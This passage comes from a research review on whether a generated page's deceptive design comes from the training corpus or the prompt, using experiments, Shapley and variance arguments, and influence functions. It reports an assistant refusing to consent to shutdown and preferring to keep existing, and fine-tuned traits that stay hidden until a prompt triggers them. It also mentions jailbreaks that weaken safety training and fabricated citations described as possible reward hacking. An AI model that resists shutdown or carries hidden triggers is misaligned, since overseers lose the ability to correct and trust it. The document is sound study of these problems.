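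### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of these studies changed a model's training data, so none can confirm Véliz's explanation. *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?* (Lin, 2026) proposes an audit that couldn't confirm it either. The audit would collect 600 designs from three kinds of AI design tool under neutral, business, creative and adversarial prompts. It could show how much prompts and tools matter, although the example prompts also change the task, from an upgrade page in the neutral condition to a cancellation page in the adversarial one.

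A better experiment would vary the corpus, the post-training and the prompt separately. Researchers could start with a collection of shop pages and make two versions of each, identical except that one contains a deceptive design. They would then train one copy of a small open model on the deceptive versions and another on the clean ones. Both copies would receive the same post-training, and the researchers would test them before and after it. The main comparisons would be:

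| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or clean training pages | Post-training and a plain request for a shop page | Inherited harm |
| With or without "resemble a real shop" | Model and task | Effect of asking for imitation |
| With or without a sales goal | Model and task | Effect of the goal |
| Revisions to raise sales or to fix something unrelated | Model and number of revisions | Effect of the goal, apart from revision |
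| Before or after post-training | Corpus and prompt | Effect of post-training |

The corpus comparison would be more informative with several mixtures, such as deceptive designs on 0%, 10% and 50% of the training pages. If models copy the frequency of these designs, their output should contain more of them as the training share rises. Another corpus could also leave out marketing advice, to test whether a model trained on shop pages without deceptive designs still invents false deadlines from general knowledge about persuasion.

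Much of the method for making paired pages already exists. In *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Alse and colleagues (2026) generated about 10,000 web pages from real ones. A large model inserted a known fault into a page, checked whether the fault was visible in the rendered page, and retried up to three times if it wasn't. The generated pages often had faults before the model inserted any, so researchers would need to check the clean versions carefully.

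The same people should label deceptive designs in the training pages and the generated pages, without knowing which is which and without seeing a model's reasons for its design. They should also run each page's scripts. Chen and colleagues' components used only HTML and CSS, so their study could easily miss deception that depends on a script, such as the lamp shop's timer.

Hand-coding limits the size of such an experiment. With rates near 50%, detecting a 15.8-point difference takes about 150 pages per condition, but detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600. Mehta and colleagues also trained a small model that finds faults in web pages with an F1 score of 84%, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. The model could help code that many pages, but it covers only five kinds of dark pattern, which don't include countdown timers or low-stock messages. Researchers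 would have to extend it and check a sample of its decisions by hand.

The hardest choice is whether to continue pretraining an existing model or train one from scratch. Continuing is affordable, but the existing model has already learned from many real shops, so the experiment would measure the effect of adding deceptive pages rather than removing them. Training from scratch would match the definition of inherited harm, but a model small enough for most researchers to afford might write shop pages too poorly for the results to apply to commercial systems.

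## Whether the cause can be divided into shares

An experiment that varied the corpus and the prompt separately would give a harm rate for every combination of the two. Ideally, we could use these rates to work out what percentage of the harm is due to the data and what percentage is due to the prompt, with the two adding up to 100. Some sets of rates allow a sensible split, but others allow several that contradict each other.

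### Four harm rates

Suppose researchers train one model on an unfiltered corpus and a twin on the same corpus without the pages that show a certain harm, then test both with a neutral prompt and with a prompt that favours the harm. These are invented results:

| Corpus | Neutral prompt | Harmful prompt | Added by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| Unfiltered | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
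| Added by the corpus | 9 points | 55 points | |

The prompt adds 4 points to one model and 50 to the other. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the level of another. Its size is 50 − 4 = 46 points, and the bottom row gives the same result, 55 − 9 = 46.

The highest rate is 59 points above the lowest. The share of that rise attributed to the corpus or the prompt depends on which is changed first, and nothing in the table favours either order. If the corpus is changed first, it accounts for 9 points and the prompt for 50, or 85% of the rise. If the prompt is changed first, it accounts for only 4 points and the corpus for 55, or 93%.

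The definitions of inherited and instruction-induced harm count the effect of the corpus first, which gives 9 points for inherited harm and 50 points for instruction-induced harm. Each number is correct under its own definition, but treating the two as shares of a total assigns the whole interaction between corpus and prompt to the prompt.

Calculating how much harm each fix would remove doesn't divide the cause into shares either. A business that uses the harmful prompt with the unfiltered model has a harm rate of 60%. Filtering the corpus would cut that to 5%, removing 92% of the harm, and changing the prompt would cut it to 10%, removing 83%. The percentages add up to 175% because most of the harm occurs only when both causes are present, so either fix would remove it.

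### Averaging over both orders

One compromise is to average the two orders:

$$\text{corpus} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(10-1)+(60-5)\right] = 32 \qquad \text{prompt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(5-1)+(60-10)\right] = 27$$

This is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the winnings of a team whose members achieve more together than apart. It extends to three or more causes, such as corpus, post-training and prompt, by averaging over every possible order of the causes. It is appealing because the shares always add up to the total (here 59), a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and causes with identical effects get equal shares.

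The Shapley split gives each cause the effect it has alone, 9 points for the corpus and 4 for the prompt, plus half of the 46-point interaction. The rule would divide the interaction equally for any model. The corpus's resulting share of 32 points can mislead a developer, because filtering this corpus lowers the harm rate by 9 points on harmless prompts and by 55 on harmful ones. The average reduction is 32 points only if exactly half of all prompts are harmful. If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, the average reduction is about 9.5 points.

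The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the harmful prompt multiplies the odds of harm by 5.2 in the filtered model and by 13.5 in the unfiltered one. These effects are much closer together than the increases in probability, which are 4 and 50 percentage points. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the total rise is 5.00, of which the corpus alone accounts for 2.40, the prompt alone for 1.65 and the interaction for 0.95. The interaction is 19% of the total on this scale, compared with 78% on the probability scale.

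There is some reason to prefer log-odds when studying how a model works. In the mixture argument, for example, a prompt multiplies the odds that a bad source is writing. But the number of people who encounter the harm depends on the ordinary rate. The worst rate in the table is 60%. It would be 37% if the two effects added in log-odds and 14% if they added in percentage points, so a developer who tested each cause alone and assumed that the effects add would underestimate it on either scale.

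### Lewontin's argument about genes and environment

Geneticists had a similar dispute about heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within a population that goes with genetic differences. Some people took a high heritability of IQ scores to mean that spending more on schools would achieve little. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a paper that first appeared in 1974, argued that such shares cannot support conclusions of this kind. The argument has four premises:

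1. When causes interact to produce a single result, there is no fact about how much of it each cause produced.
2. Analysis of variance, the statistical method behind heritability, answers a different question: how much of the variation across a population goes with variation in each cause.
3. The answer depends on which genes and environments the population happens to contain, unless the effects of genes and environment add.
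4. Such effects rarely add.

The shares therefore rarely describe how the causes work, and they can't be used to predict what will happen when someone changes one of the causes.

Lewontin illustrates the first premise with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting the bricks each man laid is a fair measure of his contribution. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other to build with, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks says nothing sensible about who contributed more. A corpus and a prompt are more like the man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks, because a prompt has an effect only through what the model has learned.

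The invented harm rates illustrate how the shares depend on the population. If half of all models were trained on the filtered corpus and half of all prompts are harmful, analysis of variance assigns 45% of the variation in harm rates to the corpus, 32% to the prompt and 23% to the interaction. If 99 models in 100 were instead trained on the unfiltered corpus, the prompt's share rises to 98% and the corpus's share falls below 2%, although the four rates haven't changed. The corpus's share is this small only because nearly every model was trained on the same one. Training every model on the filtered corpus would still cut the average harm rate from 35% to 3%.

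Lewontin calls analysis of variance "local" for this reason. A trait may show little genetic variation because genes hardly affect it, or because everyone in the population carries the same genes, and the method can't distinguish the two cases. A high genetic share doesn't rule out a remedy. Some metabolic disorders are entirely genetic, yet a change of diet can prevent most of their effects.

Removing one source of variation can even increase the total variation. With equal numbers of each model and each prompt, the variance of the four invented rates is about 571. If everyone used the harmful prompt, only the two models' rates of 5% and 60% would remain, and the variance would rise to 756.

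Lewontin recommends instead studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. The equivalent for a generative model is the function $h(D, T, x)$, and the table of four harm rates shows a small part of it.

The premise that effects rarely add rests on experiments with plants and fruit flies. Lewontin plotted the survival of fly larvae with different chromosomes at three temperatures, and many of the lines crossed, so the chromosome with the best survival at one temperature was not the best at another. These experiments provide little evidence about language models, so the question needs to be tested on them separately.

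### When a share is meaningful

The philosopher Neven Sesardic defended heritability against this argument, and Oftedal (2005) assessed the dispute in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*. Sesardic's best reply, which Oftedal accepts, is that a claim that holds only under local conditions can still be causal. For example, pressing a key moves the cursor on a screen, and it is reasonable to call the key press the cause even though it would do nothing with different software.

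Sesardic also argued that similar populations should have similar heritabilities, and that additive effects may not be so rare. Oftedal is less convinced by these replies, because it is hard to tell whether two complex environments are really similar, and Sesardic offered no direct evidence that effects are usually additive. Similarity is hard to judge for prompts too. Adding one line about sales to a system prompt leaves it looking much the same but may change the harm rate considerably.

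A share is therefore meaningful for a stated population of prompts and models. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, calculated such shares for a harmless task, thinking of uses for a plastic bottle. They gave ten versions of the prompt to twelve models and sampled 100 responses for each combination:

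| Source of variation | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Interaction of prompt and model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.6% | 33.7% |

None of the ten prompts was meant to change how many ideas a model produces, so the 4.2% doesn't show that prompts can't control that number. A prompt that asked for exactly five ideas would probably have had a large effect. Four of the ten were also minor variations, such as one with spelling mistakes, and bolder differences might have given prompts a larger share of originality. The model's share combines the effects of corpus, post-training, architecture and default settings, so it doesn't measure the effect of training data alone.

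Shares also make sense when effects nearly add. An example comes from Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, who studied distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. The teacher usually also writes the text that the student trains on. They separated these roles, using two models that they had deliberately trained to give harmful answers, one in medical tutoring and the other in sports summaries. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful answers from the student:

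| Teacher | Text from the medical model | Text from the sports model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports model | 12.8% | 16.4% |

Changing the teacher shifted the result by 40 points with one set of texts and 35 with the other, while changing the texts shifted it by 1 to 4 points. Any reasonable way of dividing the total would attribute most of the harm here to the teacher.

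But this holds only for texts as similar as these, which answered the same prompts. In a related test on a different student model, Askin and colleagues replaced varied everyday prompts with mathematics problems, and the average rate of harmful answers fell from 71.5% to about 30%. The training text has a large effect once it varies enough, as Lewontin's argument would predict.

Lewontin points out that nobody can test the same human genotype in many environments. Researchers can test one model with thousands of prompts, so they have little need to summarise the prompts' effects as a single share. Pretraining is so expensive, however, that most experiments that vary two causes in combination change a later stage of training instead of the corpus.

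### Fake citations and hidden couplings

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a larger interaction than the one in the invented example. The study put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training, with and without a request for citations. The request raised the rate of fabricated citations from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models.

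The Shapley split would attribute about 16 points to the request, the average of a 40-point rise and an 8-point fall, which describes neither kind of model. Switching to log-odds wouldn't help, because a change of scale can shrink an interaction when both effects have the same direction but can't turn a fall into a rise.

The fall is the less reliable half of the result, because a base model that Naboulsi added later fabricated more citations when asked for them. The request still had a larger effect on post-trained models. Longer answers don't fully explain this effect, since asking for citations raised fabrication more than asking for equally long answers did. Naboulsi suspects that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, but acknowledges that ordinary instruction-following could produce the same pattern. A model trained to follow instructions may supply citations even when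 it can't produce real ones.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced a behaviour that came entirely from the interaction between training data and prompt. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 invented documents about a fictional character with two traits, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having friends. After this training, the model showed neither trait. When the researchers added a system prompt that asked for the duck style and didn't mention friendship, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of its responses. The same prompts never led a model that hadn't been trained on the documents to discourage friendships.

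The results for two other characters were similar. A model trained on text about an owl-lover who also loves acacia trees named the acacia as its favourite tree in 56% of responses when prompted only to love owls. For an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity, the ambition to conquer appeared in 47% of responses to a prompt about quantum mechanics.

For Ducky, the rate is 45% with both the documents and the prompt, and 0% in the other three conditions. The Shapley split assigns half of this to each cause, as it always does when a behaviour needs both, so it adds no information. Testing each cause separately would have suggested that each was harmless.

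The two traits don't have to appear in the same document. In one version of the experiment, one set of documents paired the duck style with discouraging friendships, and another paired discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the duck style alone, and it recommended whisky in 64% of responses. No single document linked ducks to whisky, which is a problem for any method that scores training documents one at a time.

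These couplings were easier to form than natural ones might be. The owl documents described a character with two preferences, and their instructions also called for the claim that anyone who prefers a different animal prefers a different tree. That claim nearly states the rule the model later followed. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether anything similar happens in a realistic pretraining corpus.

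### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own usual instruction dataset and on the other's. They call this cross-tuning. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, to see how much the results vary by chance.

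They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model chooses how much to allocate to some purpose. One version of the prompt first asks whether the amount will be more than 74%, and the bias score measures how far this irrelevant number shifts the answer. Each score therefore measures the effect of a prompt, and the experiment tests which stage of training that effect depends on.

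Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space. They measured how well the points grouped with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

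Pretraining seems to matter more in this comparison, but the groups overlap heavily. The silhouette score of 0.104 is close to zero, and models with different pretraining were on average only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result can't be attributed to their corpora. Both instruction datasets are general collections for making a model more useful. A dataset of insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment, might have made fine-tuning look far more important.

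The clustering also hides an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning. One of the 32 biases is a form of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, the pretrained models scored near zero (0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5). After their usual fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50, and most of the cross-tuned models scored in the same direction as the usual fine-tuned version of their pretrained model. It would be misleading to assign this bias to either stage alone, because it appeared only after fine-tuning and its direction depended on pretraining.

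### Varying the pretraining data

Only an experiment that changes the pretraining data can show how the corpus interacts with later training. Askin and colleagues made this practical by pretraining a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid answers. In one task, the model could report either the first or the last item in a sequence. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", and varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%.

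Next they trained every model to give aligned answers, then briefly fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. They measured how far the misaligned answers spread to other domains, where a domain is a particular set of items and the order in which they tend to appear. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% whatever the pretraining mix. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7% to 15% as the share of misaligned pretraining data increased. The effect of the corpus therefore depended on the task, even though later training had taught all the models the aligned answers.

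The experiment has no moral content, because reporting the first item is no worse than reporting the last. Every condition also included misaligned pretraining data, so the experiment can't show what a fully filtered corpus would achieve. It does suggest that two models can behave alike after post-training and still respond differently to the next round of fine-tuning because their corpora differed.

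### Measuring fine-tuning's part in one response

All of these experiments compare rates over many responses. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) instead proposes the Tuning Contribution, which measures how much fine-tuning contributes to the model's computation on a single prompt.

A language model processes a prompt through a series of layers, each of which adds a list of numbers to a running total. To calculate TuCo, researchers run the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also compute what the same layer of the pretrained model would have added to the same running total. Call this $P_l$ for layer $l$, and let $F_l$ be the difference between it and what the fine-tuned layer actually adds. Summing over all layers, at the position of the prompt's last token, gives

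$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_l F_l \rVert}{\lVert \sum_l P_l \rVert + \lVert \sum_l F_l \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the size of a list, here the sum of its absolute values. If the pretrained parts add up to a list of size 8 and the fine-tuning parts to one of size 2, TuCo is 0.2.

If TuCo measures the influence of fine-tuning, it should be higher for chat messages, which resemble fine-tuning data, than for web extracts, which resemble pretraining data. For eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat message had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web extract at least 89% of the time. Nuti and colleagues also found that TuCo tends to fall when a prompt contains a jailbreak, an attack designed to get past a model's safety training. In most of the models tested, it was lower for successful attacks than for unsuccessful ones. Some jailbreaks may therefore work by weakening the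 influence of fine-tuning, which would be another interaction between prompt and training.

A TuCo of 0.2 still doesn't mean that fine-tuning caused 20% of a response, because a small change to the running total can turn a refusal into an answer, while a large one can leave the wording unchanged. In one test, as Nuti and colleagues gave a model more examples of refusals, TuCo rose while the difference between the final states of the fine-tuned and pretrained models at first fell. Comparing the sizes of the two parts is a little like comparing Lewontin's volumes of bricks and mortar.

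TuCo's split also attributes an interaction between pretraining and fine-tuning to pretraining alone. Once fine-tuning has altered the running total in an early layer, every later layer starts from the altered version. The pretrained layers' response to that alteration counts towards $P_l$, although it would not have happened without fine-tuning.

TuCo can't separate the data from the prompt either, because the prompt is the input to both parts of the calculation. It also requires the parameters of both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model, which the developers of most commercial assistants don't release.

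## Tracing behaviour to training documents with influence functions

TuCo compares a model before and after fine-tuning, while data attribution scores individual training examples for their contribution to a given behaviour. In the lamp shop example, data attribution would ideally identify the training documents responsible for a generated page with a false countdown.

### Three questions about a document

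A training document can be "responsible" for a false countdown on a generated shop page in several senses. It may resemble the page, perhaps because it also sells lamps. It may contain the same harm, as a mattress shop's page with a false countdown does. Or it may have made the harm more likely, so that a model trained without it would produce fewer false countdowns. A marketing essay about urgency could have this effect without looking like a shop page or containing a timer.

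Different tools suit these questions. Keyword search and embeddings both measure resemblance. BM25, a standard keyword search method, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight, while embeddings compare meaning. A classifier or a human reader can check what a document contains. Only the question about probability concerns causes, and influence functions are the best-known attempt to answer it without retraining the model.

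Different kinds of attribution methods are poor substitutes for one another. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve scoring methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The rankings from influence-style methods had almost no correlation with those from embeddings. They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where chance accuracy is 50%. Between different families of methods, accuracy exceeded 65% only for keyword search paired with embeddings. The comparison doesn't show which family is right, but a document's resemblance to an output doesn't establish that it caused the output.

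### Deriving the influence function

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document were given slightly more or less weight in training. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) derives it from the training objective in a few steps.

Let $L_i(\theta)$ be the loss on document $i$, which is minus the log probability that the model assigns to it. Training on $N$ documents looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Now give document $m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$:

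$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L_i(\theta) + \epsilon L_m(\theta)\right]$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model, and with $\epsilon = -1/N$ it is a model trained without document $m$. At a minimum, the slope in every direction is zero:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla L_i(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon \nabla L_m(\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, shows how the parameters move as the document gains weight:

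$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L_m(\theta^*) = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L_m(\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the average training loss. It records how each slope changes as each parameter changes. The last step is to convert the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. Let $f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the log probability of output $y$ after prompt $x$, a pair known as the query. By the chain rule, the influence of document $m$ is

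$$I(m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_m(\theta^*)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the training example, together with the minus sign, gives the direction in which extra weight on the document pushes the parameters. The inverse curvature matrix determines how far they move. They move little in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and much further where the loss is nearly flat. The gradient of the query then converts this movement into a change in the output's log probability.

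A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the output more likely. Removing the document would change $f$ by roughly $-I(m)/N$.

### A widespread habit has no influential document

A one-parameter model illustrates what influence scores can miss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training documents show some habit, and the model learns only the rate $p$ at which to show it. Matching the frequency in the data gives $p = 0.1$.

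For a document with the habit, the loss is $-\log p$ and its gradient is $-1/p = -10$. The curvature of the average loss is $1/(p(1-p))$, about 11.1, so its inverse is 0.09. If the quantity of interest is the rate, the query gradient is 1. The document's influence is therefore $-1 \times 0.09 \times (-10) = 0.9$, and removing it should lower the rate by $0.9/1000 = 0.0009$. Retraining without it gives $99/999 = 0.0991$, a drop of 0.0009, as predicted.

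Removing all 100 documents lowers the rate of false countdowns to zero, so the behaviour comes entirely from the corpus, yet no single document accounts for even a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who looked for one document that caused the behaviour would find none, and could wrongly conclude that the model hadn't inherited it.

The usual choice of $f$, the log probability, makes this worse. On that scale, each of the 100 documents has an influence of 9. If only one document in 1,000 showed the habit, its influence would be 999. Influence scores therefore work much better for rare, memorised text than for common habits, which are the more likely source of harm in default output.

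The obvious remedy is to score documents as a group, but the standard group estimate adds up the individual scores, so it can't capture interactions among documents, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out. In the toy case the sum is 0.09, which would leave a rate of 1% instead of zero. Redundancy can make this small error much larger. Suppose a corpus has ten copies of a page and any three are enough for the model to memorise it. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each scores about zero, though removing all ten would prevent the model from memorising the page. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that a group's total effect can be much larger than the sum of its members' effects.

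Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) reported more encouraging results in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. Across a range of real datasets, the predicted effects of removing large groups of training examples correlated well with the actual effects, although the sizes were often far off. They also showed mathematically that this correlation need not always hold. A group score may therefore be useful for deciding which of two sets of documents matters more, but not for estimating how much removing them would reduce harm.

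### What the approximations leave out

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single lowest point of the loss. Real training stops earlier, and many settings of the parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues follow earlier work in replacing $H$ with a better-behaved approximation, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and adding a small constant to its diagonal (damping).

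This makes the calculation possible but changes what it measures. It now estimates the effect of adjusting the trained model slightly to one document while keeping it close to its current parameters and its current outputs on everything else. That is a more local change than retraining on $D^-$, the corpus without the harmful documents. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex new mechanism.

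Size is the other obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curvature matrix has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. The main methods differ in how they avoid it:

- **Plain gradient similarity** replaces the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which amounts to ignoring it. A document scores highly if its gradient points in a similar direction to the query's. This is the cheapest option.
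- **TrackStar** compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection. It estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, and reduces the weight of directions common to all the queries, such as those from a shared question template. It then scales every gradient to the same length, so that long documents don't win merely by having large gradients.
- **K-FAC** treats each layer of the network separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. **EK-FAC** adds a correction to the strength of the curvature in each direction.

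Even an accurate approximation to the formula may poorly predict the results of retraining on changed data. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies found that influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the data. The scores are best treated as predictions that need testing.

### From one strange reply to a whole corpus

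Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to language models with tens of billions of parameters. In one of their queries, a person tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant declines and writes that it would prefer to continue existing.

For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared little with this reply beyond short strings of words. One was a news report about a government that had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, seems lonely and doesn't want the crew to leave. Others described a man close to death in a desert and a day of chronic illness. These passages shared the reply's theme of wanting to stay or go on living, but little of its wording.

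Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs don't come from memorising a few documents. Grosse and colleagues also concluded that role-playing behaviour of this kind comes from imitating similar examples rather than from sophisticated planning. The evidence for this is suggestive, but the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant and the influence scores came from a pretrained model, so the scores don't measure what post-training contributed. The team also searched only a fraction of the corpus and used only some of the model's parameters.

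*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) scored the influence of 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. The models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each factual question. For simple mathematics, a document that influenced the answer to one question often had a similar influence on answers to others of the same type, and the most influential documents often demonstrated the method with formulas or code. Similarly, if a model had assembled a false countdown from programming tutorials and marketing advice, the documents that most influenced it might contain no deception.

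Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed the need to sample the corpus. They developed TrackStar and used it to search all 365 million passages on which they had trained a model with 8 billion parameters. The index of compressed gradients alone took up 87 terabytes. For about 5,400 facts, they compared its results with those of keyword search:

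| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

The last column comes from a test in which the finished model took one more training step on a retrieved passage. Keyword search was better at finding passages that contain the fact, but the passages TrackStar found made the answer more probable. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

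The test favours TrackStar because it measures the effect of a single training step on one passage, which is almost exactly what gradient methods predict. Removing that passage before training could have a different effect. But the influential passages make sense on inspection. When the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed the city from the first name.

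Chang and colleagues also found that, for facts that appeared more than 10,000 times in the corpus, fewer of the top passages stated the fact. Odd questions explain part of this. The model may also have learned these facts early, so the relevant passages had very small gradients by the end of training. For the same reason, in addition to the dilution in the toy case, scores computed at the final checkpoint could miss the sources of common harms.

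### A test that removed the answer

None of these studies retrained a model to check whether the top documents had taught it the behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) built such a check in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property that a model could learn, such as a rule of grammar, and removed every sentence they could find that showed it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the removed sentences had evidently made the difference on these. Finally, they computed influence scores for the first model and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

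The models used the GPT-2 architecture and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The grammar tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and a model passed if it assigned the correct sentence a higher probability. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This subtraction cancels what the two sentences share, such as the word "boy".

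The facts were relations such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model had to rank the right answer first in three different wordings. For each fact that the full model had learned, the team removed the sentences that mention both names and, if a name was rare enough, those that mention it alone. They tested facts on a model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and on another trained on Wikipedia. The results for the largest models were:

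| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten from the removed set (best method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
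| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

The scores are clearly informative, but in most rows about half or more of the top ten came from outside the removed set. K-FAC did best on all four grammar tests, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Keyword search had a perfect score for "himself" because the relevant sentences contain that word. It matched the best influence method on questions and did worse than the best method on the rest.

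Many of the apparent mistakes were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee" doesn't contain a reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine forms. On the Wikipedia facts, K-FAC's top ten contained both names only 19% of the time and one of them 66% of the time. Some hits were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a lot of weight.

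The experiment can't show whether these related sentences were false alarms or real causes, which would require training another model without them. The drop in accuracy on facts was also small, partly because the filtered model got some facts right that the full Common Corpus model had got wrong. Of the roughly 113 facts that the full model knew, the filtered model lost 52. It still knew the others without the sentences that most obviously taught them, either because the filter missed some wordings or because the model could infer the answer from other text.

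This is probably a favourable case for tracing harm. Sindlinger and colleagues deliberately chose properties that depend on identifiable sentences, whereas a tendency to pressure customers could come from many kinds of text. But their models were small, and they trained each one only once. Larger models tend to show more abstract patterns of influence, so the proportions could change in either direction.

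### Toxic text

Work on toxicity turns up the same mixture of useful and irrelevant hits. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. It averaged the gradients of toxic continuations from RealToxicityPrompts into one query and used EK-FAC to score every training document against it. It then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model.

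Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% and made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. One reason was that the high-scoring documents often contained common harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the". A toxic sentence is mostly normal English, so its gradient largely reflects how to write English.

Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic continuations, much as Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted the incorrect sentence. They also scored individual tokens, because one insult in a long document shouldn't condemn the rest. Finally, instead of deleting the selected tokens, they penalised the model during training for giving them a high probability. The table shows the result for a model with a billion parameters. Toxicity is the probability that at least one of 25 continuations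 was toxic, and lower perplexity means better prediction of ordinary text:

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 59.1% | 18.7 |
| Remove documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 |
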